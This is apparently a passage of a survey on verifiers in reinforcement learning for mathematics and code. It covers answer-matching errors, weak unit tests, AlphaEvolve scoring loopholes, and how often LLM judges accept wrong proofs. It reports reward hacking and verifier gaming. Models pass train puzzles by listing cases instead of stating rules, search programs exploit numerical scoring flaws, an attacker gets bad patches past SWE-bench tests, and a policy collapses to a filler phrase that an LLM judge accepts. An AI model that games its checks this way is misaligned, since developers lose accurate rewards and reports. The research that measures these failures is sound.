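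Larger models make these mistakes too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which every right answer from the small model had come from flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, but four of those answers came from flawed reasoning. For o4-mini, it was 12 of 25 correct answers. The problems were selected because they invite flawed reasoning, so these rates would be lower on an ordinary test.

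### When the matching itself goes wrong

A checker can also misjudge the answer. Researchers usually measure this with precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Recall is 1 minus the false negative rate.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on one model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o as the reference grader; it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Every checker had a precision of at least 0.99 on every dataset. Average recall was 0.86 for the simplest checker, which mainly compares strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the other two, which interpret LaTeX. The lowest recall was 0.78, for the string-based checker on one of the harder datasets.

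The rejected answers included 45° where the key had π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key had the symbol for "n choose 4". Recall also fell as the answering models got stronger, because they solved harder problems whose answers can take more forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that developers may need a language model to compare very complex answers.

Other audits suggest that many rejections are mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite one that examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. They also report that changing only the extraction method can change a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. In another study they cite, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had labelled wrong were right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

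To find the causes, Xin tested the checkers without any model. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were the same program, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed about half the time.

Most of the errors had little to do with mathematics. With Math-Verify's default LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. The checker accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a period or a line break. Models don't produce such variants as often as the audit did, so these percentages aren't error rates for real training. Still, two laboratories can report different scores for the same answers because they set up the checker differently.

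The audit also found a false positive. The three-stage checker described earlier accepts a number if

|answer − key| ≤ 0.0001 × |key|

This is a relative tolerance, so the permitted error grows with the key. When the key is 40, an answer can be off by 0.004, so 41 fails. When the key is 10,000, an answer can be off by 1, so 10,001 passes. At a million, an answer can be off by 100. Xin tested answers that were wrong by exactly 1, and this checker rejected all 1,081 with a key below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a key of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all of these answers.

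A relative tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals, where a small discrepancy may come from rounding, but not for counting problems, where a missed case or a miscounted endpoint often leaves the answer off by one. If the question about primes asked for the value of n² + n + 41 at n = 100, the key would be 10,141 and this checker would also accept 10,140 and 10,142. Requiring an exact match whenever the key is a whole number would fix this.

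Some tolerances are much wider. Ren and colleagues counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 5% of the key. If the key is 40, that rule accepts anything from 38 to 42, including the tempting wrong answer 41.

### Cheap and hard to game, up to a point

Despite these faults, there is a good case for matching answers. The program takes very little compute, and a model can't get a wrong number accepted by writing persuasively. Gupta and Joshi think developers are right to choose rule-based rewards because they resist hacking. Huang and colleagues' training results support this view, since the reward from a rule-based checker stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment of the answers. Most matching errors are false negatives, which usually do less harm than false positives.

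But the precision of 0.99 applies only to answers. In Guo and colleagues' data, 49.6% of the solutions with right answers had sound reasoning. All 58 sound solutions reached the right answer, but so did 59 of the 88 unsound ones. As a test of reasoning, answer matching therefore had a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 67%, which makes J about 0.33.

Since J is positive, training should still favor sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a similar argument for answer-only rewards. Its theory predicts that these rewards encourage correct reasoning on the training problems, but the paper cautions that the effect may not carry over to other problems.

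But J is a guide only if the errors are random, and these may not be. A model could learn to guess from patterns or recall answers more often. Guo and colleagues studied models only after training, so we can't tell from their figures whether the rewards created the bad reasoning or failed to remove it.

The choice of questions can reduce the problem. Ren and colleagues' judges flagged 42% of solutions on one set of expert-level mathematics problems, but only 16% on a physics benchmark that was also very hard. The researchers suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than the formulas the physics problems ask for.

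A final-answer checker can't grade a proof, whatever tolerance or answer format it uses. Of the 204 problems Guo and colleagues collected, 58 were proof problems with no final answer to match. The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime is of this kind. A developer could turn it into a true-or-false question, but a model that guessed at random would then earn the reward half the time.

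## Unit tests and numerical checks: passing the cases that were tried

Executable tests include unit tests, which run a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. For a construction, such as an arrangement of spheres, developers write a program that measures and scores it. They can also test a general rule on examples.

The false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime passes its first forty tests, from n = 0 to n = 39. A program that answered "prime" to every input would also pass these tests.

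One failed test refutes a general claim if the test is correct, but no number of passes can prove it, because n can be any whole number. Passes are still evidence, and their strength depends on which cases were tested. For 14 of the whole numbers n from 0 to 99, the polynomial's value is not prime. Testing ten different n chosen at random from that range would find at least one of the 14 about 80% of the time, while testing the forty smallest would find none.

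### What larger test suites find

HumanEval, an older set of 164 short Python tasks, shows how much a short list of tests can miss. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, the largest drops in models' pass rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. About 11% of the benchmark's reference solutions were wrong.

Tests for larger programs have similar gaps. In a 2026 audit by Rajan, an automated attacker tried to get incorrect patches past the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% when it had only one attempt. For R2E-Gym, a similar collection, the figure was at least 25%. These figures measure how many of the test suites a deliberate attack can fool, not how often an ordinary wrong patch passes.

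Adding tests can replace false positives with false negatives. In the audit, language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Rajan's audit examined the tests but did not train a model on them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Five runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and five otherwise identical runs used an extended version of MBPP with about 105 tests per task.

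Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher under the original tests. But on tasks kept out of training, which Zhang always graded with the extra tests, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points. The experiment could not reliably detect a gap that small, but its results made a gap above about 0.75 points unlikely. The weak tests had inflated the reward without much harming what the models learned.

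Some programs that appeared to be false positives were correct. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were incorrect. Most of the others failed for reasons such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs.

That still leaves more than 1,300 wrong programs that earned full reward. These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, the extra tests rejected every program that had passed, so the update rewarded only wrong programs.

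The model didn't learn to exploit gaps in the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. For the most common persistent error, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the model had not settled on one program that passed the tests. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the tests let existing errors through and that training did not teach the model new ones.

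This is probably because the errors had no common trigger. Mishandling an untested case in one task doesn't help with the next, so the model had no general trick to learn. Longer runs with two other small models also showed no increase in these errors, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise for one of them. A larger model working on longer tasks might still find a trick that these models did not.

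Developers can look for weak tests before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and ran them against both sets of tests. The tasks with the most apparent false positives in this check were mostly the ones with the most during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the apparent false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes a related check called fuzzing, in which developers feed the verifier many varied responses and look for wrong ones that it accepts.

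### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

Weak tests are more dangerous when one trick works on every task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trick in train puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must explain the labels with a general rule written in a logic programming language. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

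The usual checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. Some models found no rule but passed by listing the eastbound trains individually. Others disguised the list as a rule whose conditions named individual cars, so that a train counted as eastbound if it contained any of those cars.

Helff and colleagues graded each answer twice to detect both versions. The second time, they changed the names of the trains and cars but kept their colors and other properties. For example, train 0 might become t1, and its red car might become c1. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. The method needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

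The test used 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows results for some of the models. A shortcut is an answer that passed the usual checker but failed after the renaming.

| Model | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the 250 hard puzzles | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
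| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Counting shortcuts as solutions would have reversed the ranking on the hard puzzles. Under the usual checker, GPT-5 nano would have passed about 77% of them and GPT-5 about 50%. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also found more real solutions.

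Helff and colleagues describe taking shortcuts as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. None of the eight models they classed as trained without such rewards took a shortcut, but two of the OLMo models trained with them didn't either. The researchers also had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1 was trained with verifiable rewards for longer than OLMo-3 and did take some shortcuts, which suggests that the amount of this training matters.

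A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the usual checker, and the other from the checker that renamed the trains and cars. With the usual checker, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the other score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero. This was one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle, but it shows that the checker alone can produce the shortcut.

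Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A false rule that fits every train in the puzzle passes both checks. The claim about primes is such a rule, because it fits all forty tested cases without mentioning any of them. A new case such as n = 40 would expose it. Choosing better cases doesn't help, though, if the model can change the tests, as models have sometimes done in coding tasks.

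### Loopholes in scoring programs

Mathematicians run into similar problems when they use AI to search for constructions. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models write programs, scores what the programs produce, and gives the higher-scoring programs back to the models to modify. The search doesn't train the models, but it keeps programs that score well, including any that exploit a mistake in the scoring.

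Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the system on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The mathematicians also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions.

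This happened on the first problem they tried, which asked for a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, which usually means sampling the function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve eventually proposed very irregular functions that exploited the estimate and got impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues say that next time they would allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width. A program can integrate these exactly, and the same restriction had worked well on related problems.

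Another loophole came from the gaps between data points. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain, given the share of possible links that are present. Mathematicians already know the curve that gives this minimum for every share. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph, and the scoring program joined the points with straight lines. The goal was to minimise the area under these lines. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, where no network exists. AlphaEvolve chose its points to exploit this and got an area smaller than the proven minimum.

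The mathematicians replaced the straight lines with a bound they could prove for the spaces between points, and the search converged on the correct curve. They had noticed the problem because they knew the answer. On an open problem, a score that is slightly too good could look like a discovery.

Rounding can also make a scoring program give a wrong score. Computers usually do arithmetic with about 16 significant digits, which is fast but inexact. In one problem, the score depended on where a function last changes sign, and a small rounding error can hide a sign change. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast checker of this kind, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related sphere-packing problem, they had to use exact fractions and extra digits.

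Exact arithmetic isn't always necessary, because a proof can sometimes cover the remaining error. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. The program that scored its arrangements added up the overlaps, but rounding often kept the total from reaching zero. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, mathematicians could prove that an exact arrangement existed.

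A guaranteed result may be slightly weaker than an estimate. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve's best object had an estimated volume of 1.84, but a rigorous calculation guaranteed only that it was at least 1.81. That was still more than the estimated 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

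An accurate score can still suggest a false pattern. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of numbers with few different sums and products, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime. For primes near a billion, it found sets slightly better than the best known general rate. Georgiev and colleagues think this advantage arises because the sets are relatively small, and that it would disappear for larger sets.

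The choice of cases caused a similar problem in a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve had to write a program for square grids of any size, but its score counted only grids whose side length was a perfect square. It found the best tiling for those grids. One such program gave inconsistent results on other sizes.

Only a proof can establish that a pattern holds in every case. AlphaEvolve found a promising construction of Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. The construction was scored on many different primes. Deep Think, another Google system, then derived a formula for the size of the sets and wrote a proof. The formula matched the computed sizes for several primes, which gave the mathematicians some confidence in the proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned it into a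 formal proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the mathematicians had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

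## How often LLM judges accept a wrong proof

An LLM judge reads a whole argument in ordinary language, so it can grade proofs that have no final answer to match and no program to run, but it also accepts many wrong ones. In a July 2026 test on proofs that were hard to grade, the strictest judges accepted a little over a quarter of the wrong proofs, and the most lenient accepted 62%.

### From a proof to a verdict

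Most judges are general-purpose language models with a grading prompt. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt for ProofAutoGrader, a Google DeepMind grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contains the problem, a reference solution, guidelines for awarding points and the proof to grade. The instructions are to study the reference, check every step of the proof and watch for solutions that "pretend" to be correct. The model writes out its analysis and ends with a score of 7, 6, 1 or 0 between two tags. A program then extracts only the score.

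In IMO-GradingBench, a second test by Luong and colleagues, the judge gets less help, seeing only the problem and the proof. It must end its response with "correct", "almost", "partial" or "incorrect". If the last word is something else, another model extracts the verdict from the response.

The task is much easier with a trustworthy answer to compare against. In the July 2026 test, the open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 61% of wrong proofs when it judged them unaided. When the researchers had it compare other judges' reports with an expert's written analysis of the same proof, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

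### What the 2026 tests found

In the newest study, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models on solutions with planted errors. They started from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad. For each new version, they picked a target grade at random and added errors that should lower the score to that grade, such as applying a lemma without justifying it. Experts then graded the 48 solutions.

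The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, the level at which some education researchers consider automated scoring acceptable. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. Taking the majority grade from 16 attempts improved agreement by only about 5%.

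Most of the errors were scores that were too high. Ospanov and colleagues looked more closely at four models. On a scale of 0 to 7, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.4 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Kimi-K2.5 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

Six problems are a small sample, so the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions from four competitions. The model wrote a flawed solution, checked whether its errors fitted the target grade, and revised it until it had approved the result twice in a row, with a limit of five rounds. Experts audited 50 of these solutions, and their grades were within one point of the target about 83% of the time. On olympiad problems from the same year, the judges agreed slightly more with the intended grades for the machine-made errors than with the experts' grades for the handmade ones. Tests that use machine-made errors may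 therefore slightly overstate how well a judge grades.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges accept a wrong proof, which agreement on grades doesn't show. The July test used 888 proofs that models had written for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. They read each proof to the end because a model's proof often contains a harmless slip before the fatal error.

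The table shows the error rates for some of the judges, along with J, which is 1 minus the two rates.

| Judge | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 0.34 |
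| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 0.34 |

Most of these judges were much better at accepting correct proofs than at rejecting wrong ones. The two that caught the most wrong proofs also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. Models that wrote proofs well did not always judge them well. Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-highest score for writing undergraduate proofs, but as a judge it accepted the largest share of wrong ones.

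Kong and colleagues score each judge by the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of wrong proofs it rejected. The best score was 76.0. When they counted a verdict only if the judge's reasons also matched the expert's, the best score fell to 65.1, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model rejected 70.6% of the wrong proofs, but only 55.8% for the right reasons. So about a fifth of its correct rejections rested on a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

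These rates probably overstate how often the same judges would err on an ordinary mix of proofs. To build the test, the researchers had a smaller model grade each candidate proof several times and dropped those with an obvious verdict. The judges are also older models, and newer ones may do better.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) found similar results without selecting for cases that were hard to judge. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts and seven LLM judges graded them from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The judges were especially generous in combinatorics, where Llama's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'.

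Research-level proofs are harder to collect because few people can judge whether they are correct. For *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) assembled 21 AI-written proofs from the First Proof challenge, of which experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. Sun compared ordinary judges with a stricter system built on the same generation of OpenAI models, and ran each three times.

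| Method | Invalid proofs missed (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof, with strict instructions | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4 judges one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Strict step-by-step system | 0 | 3 |

The strict system splits a proof into steps and tries to rewrite each one in more detail without changing the argument. For each step, it lists the facts used from elsewhere in the proof and the results used from outside it. A step passes only if the expanded argument is valid and each outside result has a proof or an exact source. To declare a step flawed, the system must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, then recheck the objection. It accepts the proof only if every step passes.

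This method caught every invalid proof, including one that all three simpler methods had accepted. But it judged only 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as judging one sentence at a time. With so few proofs, the difference between missing one invalid proof and missing none could easily be chance. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked to find flaws or gaps, but suspects that the model had seen discussions of these public problems during training.

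Older judges could be far more generous. In the 2025 olympiad test described earlier, o3-mini gave its own solutions about twenty times as many points as human graders did. Later that year, *RefGrader* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect solutions but had trouble deciding how much partial credit they deserved. Judges have improved since o3-mini, but so have the proofs, and stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to see.

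### How averages hide wrong verdicts

Google DeepMind's grader agrees closely with human experts on models' average scores, but Luong and colleagues advise using it alongside human checks whenever an individual grade matters. They had it grade work by 14 models that human experts had already graded, then averaged each model's scores over 30 problems. The grader's averages and the experts' averages had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

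One reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model writes 15 correct proofs and 15 wrong ones, and a judge rejects five of the correct proofs and accepts five of the wrong ones. The judge's total of 15 successes is right, but a third of its verdicts are wrong. Correlation also doesn't detect constant generosity, since a judge that scored every solution one point higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them.

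A confusion matrix counts how often each human grade coincides with each machine grade. For the 840 solutions by the 14 models, the grader most often confused "incorrect" with "partial", a mistake that wouldn't let a wrong proof pass as correct. But Luong and colleagues also report that the grader tends to score too high and sometimes misses serious logical errors.

The same base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better at the easier task of deciding whether a final answer matched the key. It made 9 mistakes in 800 cases, accepting one wrong answer and rejecting eight correct ones. When it had to sort 1,000 proofs into the four grades without a reference solution, it chose the right grade 44.3% of the time. The best model, o3, managed 54.0%. Guessing would get about 25%, since the test has roughly equal numbers of each grade.

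On the university-level test, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest of the seven judges' to that of human experts, because its two kinds of error partly cancelled out. It passed 72.2% of the proofs, and the experts passed 67.7%. It accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones. At these rates, it would pass about 594 sound proofs and 128 flawed ones in a batch of 1,000, so nearly 18% of the proofs it passed would be flawed.

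A judge with these faults can still help choose among attempts. Scores from *ProofGrader*, an evaluator described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, differ from expert scores by an average of 0.926 points out of 7. When it picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points. Those of a simple yes-or-no judge averaged 2.48, and choosing by the experts' scores would have given 4.62. This task only requires ranking the solutions, and even the best of 16 may be wrong.

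### Why flawed steps get through

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, read reports in which LLM judges had accepted wrong proofs. Two patterns were common in every model. In some reports, the judge repeated the flawed step and called it valid. In others, it invented an argument missing from the proof and accepted the proof as if it contained that argument.

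An inequality problem in Luong and colleagues' study shows how a judge can repeat a flaw. The problem gives four positive numbers x, y, z and t with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The proof correctly adds that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt. It then "substitutes" the second fact into the first and concludes that

8 × (xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt

This doesn't follow. Both xyzt and the expression on the left are at most 2(x + y + z + t), but that doesn't determine which of them is larger. If x = 100 and the other three numbers are 1, the given condition holds, since 206 ≥ 100, but the conclusion fails, since 25.3 < 100. ProofAutoGrader repeated the substitution and approved it, but the human grader gave the solution 0 out of 7.

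The false proof about primes cites "the standard sieve argument" without stating the rule behind it. A judge that knows the rule might fill it in and accept the conclusion without checking whether the proof meets the rule's condition.

Missing pieces are also hard to notice because every sentence in the proof can be true. Kong and colleagues classified 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 had accepted. In 74 of them, the main fault was a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument. Another 25 had structural faults, such as an unfinished argument or a reference to the wrong earlier step.

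### Does a judge share the prover's blind spots?

A model that judges its own proof may miss an error it made when writing it, possibly because it favors its own style or lacks the knowledge needed to spot the error.

In the university-level test, judges showed little favoritism toward proofs from their own model family. After accounting for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each judge, Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges scored these proofs between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher on a scale of 0 to 1. Still, Ospanov and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their comparison because it had written the machine-made errors, and earlier work had found that models tend to approve their own output.

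Missing knowledge looks like the bigger problem. Sun found that the ordinary judge was typically fooled by two of the invalid research proofs. Both made false specialist claims within a rigorous-looking argument, in areas the model didn't know well. A judge from another company could also miss such claims if its training left the same gap.

Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven model set-ups proved 31 doctoral-level theorems with how well they judged other proofs of the same theorems. Stronger provers rejected more of the wrong proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they also tended to reject more of the correct ones, so proving ability did little to predict a judge's overall score. When judging, GPT-5.5 also overlooked many reasoning and structural faults of kinds it seldom committed in its own proofs.

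Asking the same judge several times removes only some of its mistakes. Kong and colleagues trained a judge on expert annotations, and it accepted 23% of wrong proofs in a separate set of 94 when it read each proof once. They then had it read each proof eight times and accepted only those it approved every time. If its errors had been independent, a wrong proof would have passed less than once in 100,000 cases. Instead, 15% still passed, so the judge must have missed many of the same errors every time. The stricter rule reduced the share of correct proofs accepted only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

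### Rewarding proofs of false statements

Models asked to prove a false theorem often produce a proof anyway, and judges often accept the false premise. Gonzalez and colleagues found this with a few of their own problems that contained mistakes.

One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some solvers invented properties to make the argument work. One claimed that the polynomials in two variables x and y form a principal ideal domain, meaning that every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. The polynomials with no constant term are a counterexample, because they include both x and y, and only constants divide both. Human experts gave such proofs 0 and noted that the solver hadn't realized the statement was false. Nearly every frontier judge gave 0.9, and GPT-5.2 Pro called one argument "mathematically sound and well-structured".

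LLM judges made the opposite mistake on a problem about minimum spanning trees, the cheapest sets of links that connect a network. The problem asked for a proof that the tree is unique if and only if two properties hold, but uniqueness does not imply both of them. One solution gave a valid counterexample to the first property. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample correct but scored the solution 0.75, deducting points because it refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.9 for a similar reason, although it described the solver's insight as "superior to the flawed problem statement".

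Gonzalez and colleagues present this as a case of judges penalizing the truth, but DeepSeek-V3 also praised the solution for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to uniqueness. A human expert who graded GPT-5 Pro's answer to the same problem identified that claim as false and gave the answer 0.25. If the two were grading the same answer, which seems likely, DeepSeek-V3's score was too high because it missed this error, even though it also deducted points for a part that was right.

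Sometimes a judge recognizes that a claim is false and gives credit anyway. A third problem asked for a symmetric Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons, which a known theorem rules out for six or more sets. Gemini 3 Pro cited the theorem but still gave one attempted construction 0.5. Llama 4 Maverick gave the same construction 0.9 and praised its rigor. The human grades were not entirely consistent either. One expert called Claude Sonnet 4.5's construction wrong, pointed out that it was impossible, and still gave it 0.75.

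These few examples can't show how often judges accept a false premise, but they suggest asking separately whether the theorem is true before grading the proof. If a prompt supplies a flawed theorem and a scoring scheme, the judge may grade how closely the proof follows the problem as stated instead of whether the proof is correct.

### Sound proofs that judges reject

Judges also reject correct proofs. In the error analysis by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 of them, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, treating harmless notation, equivalent wording or a routine omission as a serious error.

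An unfamiliar method can have the same effect. Luong and colleagues describe a geometry solution that used a completely different method from the reference solution. Its main lemma was false as written because it left out a necessary condition, but adding the condition made it easy to prove. The human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7, and ProofAutoGrader gave it 0.

Some of these rejections come from conventions that specialists leave unstated. Sun's strict system rejected a research proof that divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, because the stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero. Experts in that area normally assume these entries are positive. A journal referee might ask the author to add a sentence, but few would call the theorem unproved. The ordinary judges in the same test also rejected valid proofs, sometimes because of gaps that didn't exist.

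LLM judges' strictness varies by subject. In the university-level test, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because the models penalized proofs that didn't derive steps specialists take for granted.

Over-strict judging matters most when the majority of proofs are correct. If GPT-5.5 kept its error rates from the July test and 90% of the proofs in a batch were correct, about 72% of those it rejected would be correct. A developer who uses a judge to screen a strong model's work may therefore discard many correct proofs and still accept some wrong ones.

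### Prompts that bring out errors

The wording of the prompt can greatly change how strict a judge is. Naik and colleagues tested two frontier models and four smaller open models on human-graded olympiad proofs. On the two datasets with point scores, they counted any proof with less than full marks as wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One step-by-step prompt made judges so strict that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%, mostly because it rejected correct proofs.

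The smaller models mainly struggled to reject wrong proofs. Naik and colleagues wanted to know whether these models lacked the ability or just the right instructions, so they had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for better prompts for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The test proofs included 140 wrong ones, whose errors GPT-5 Mini had marked using reference solutions. The search produced 12 prompts, each suited to different faults. The instruction in one is to look for lemmas with simple counterexamples. In another, it is to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairing, which uses the judge's habit of filling gaps to find errors.

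GPT-OSS-120B found the marked error in 137 of the 140 wrong proofs with at least one prompt. With the strictest prompt alone, it found only 108. These April 2026 results suggest that the model could recognize most of the errors but often didn't check for them. The prompts were chosen using these same 140 proofs, so the 98% detection rate may not hold for new ones. With the same prompts, Qwen3.5-35B detected only 90 errors.

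Rejecting every proof that any of the 12 prompts objected to would also be far too strict, since the prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A second search therefore looked for a combination that worked on both correct and wrong proofs. The resulting method called the judge 12 times, five with a general prompt and seven with specialized ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On one set of olympiad proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. The share of proofs that got the same verdict three times in a row also rose, from 76.8% to 92.0%.

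To assign point scores, Ospanov and colleagues have a model argue for every grade from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each justification is. Their method makes further model calls on the grades that have rated well so far or that it has rarely checked. Compared with a majority vote, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63 and reduced the model's average over-grading from 1.33 points to 0.34. Qwen3.5-27B's agreement also improved, but it went from giving 1.89 points too many on average to giving 0.98 too few. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't judge a proof of an open problem.

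## Wording, layout and length that sway a judge

An LLM judge may accept a response because of how it looks or sounds, even if it contains no mathematics. Suppose a judge receives the question about n² + n + 41, the answer key 40, and a response that is a single punctuation mark. Rejecting this response should be much easier than finding a flaw in a proof, because it has no number to compare with the key, but many judges have accepted such responses.

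### Near-empty answers marked correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, they were training a policy with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B, which was given each question, the reference answer and the policy's response. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the judge kept accepting them even though the policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only the sort of phrase that introduces a solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 94% of its responses became the same phrase.

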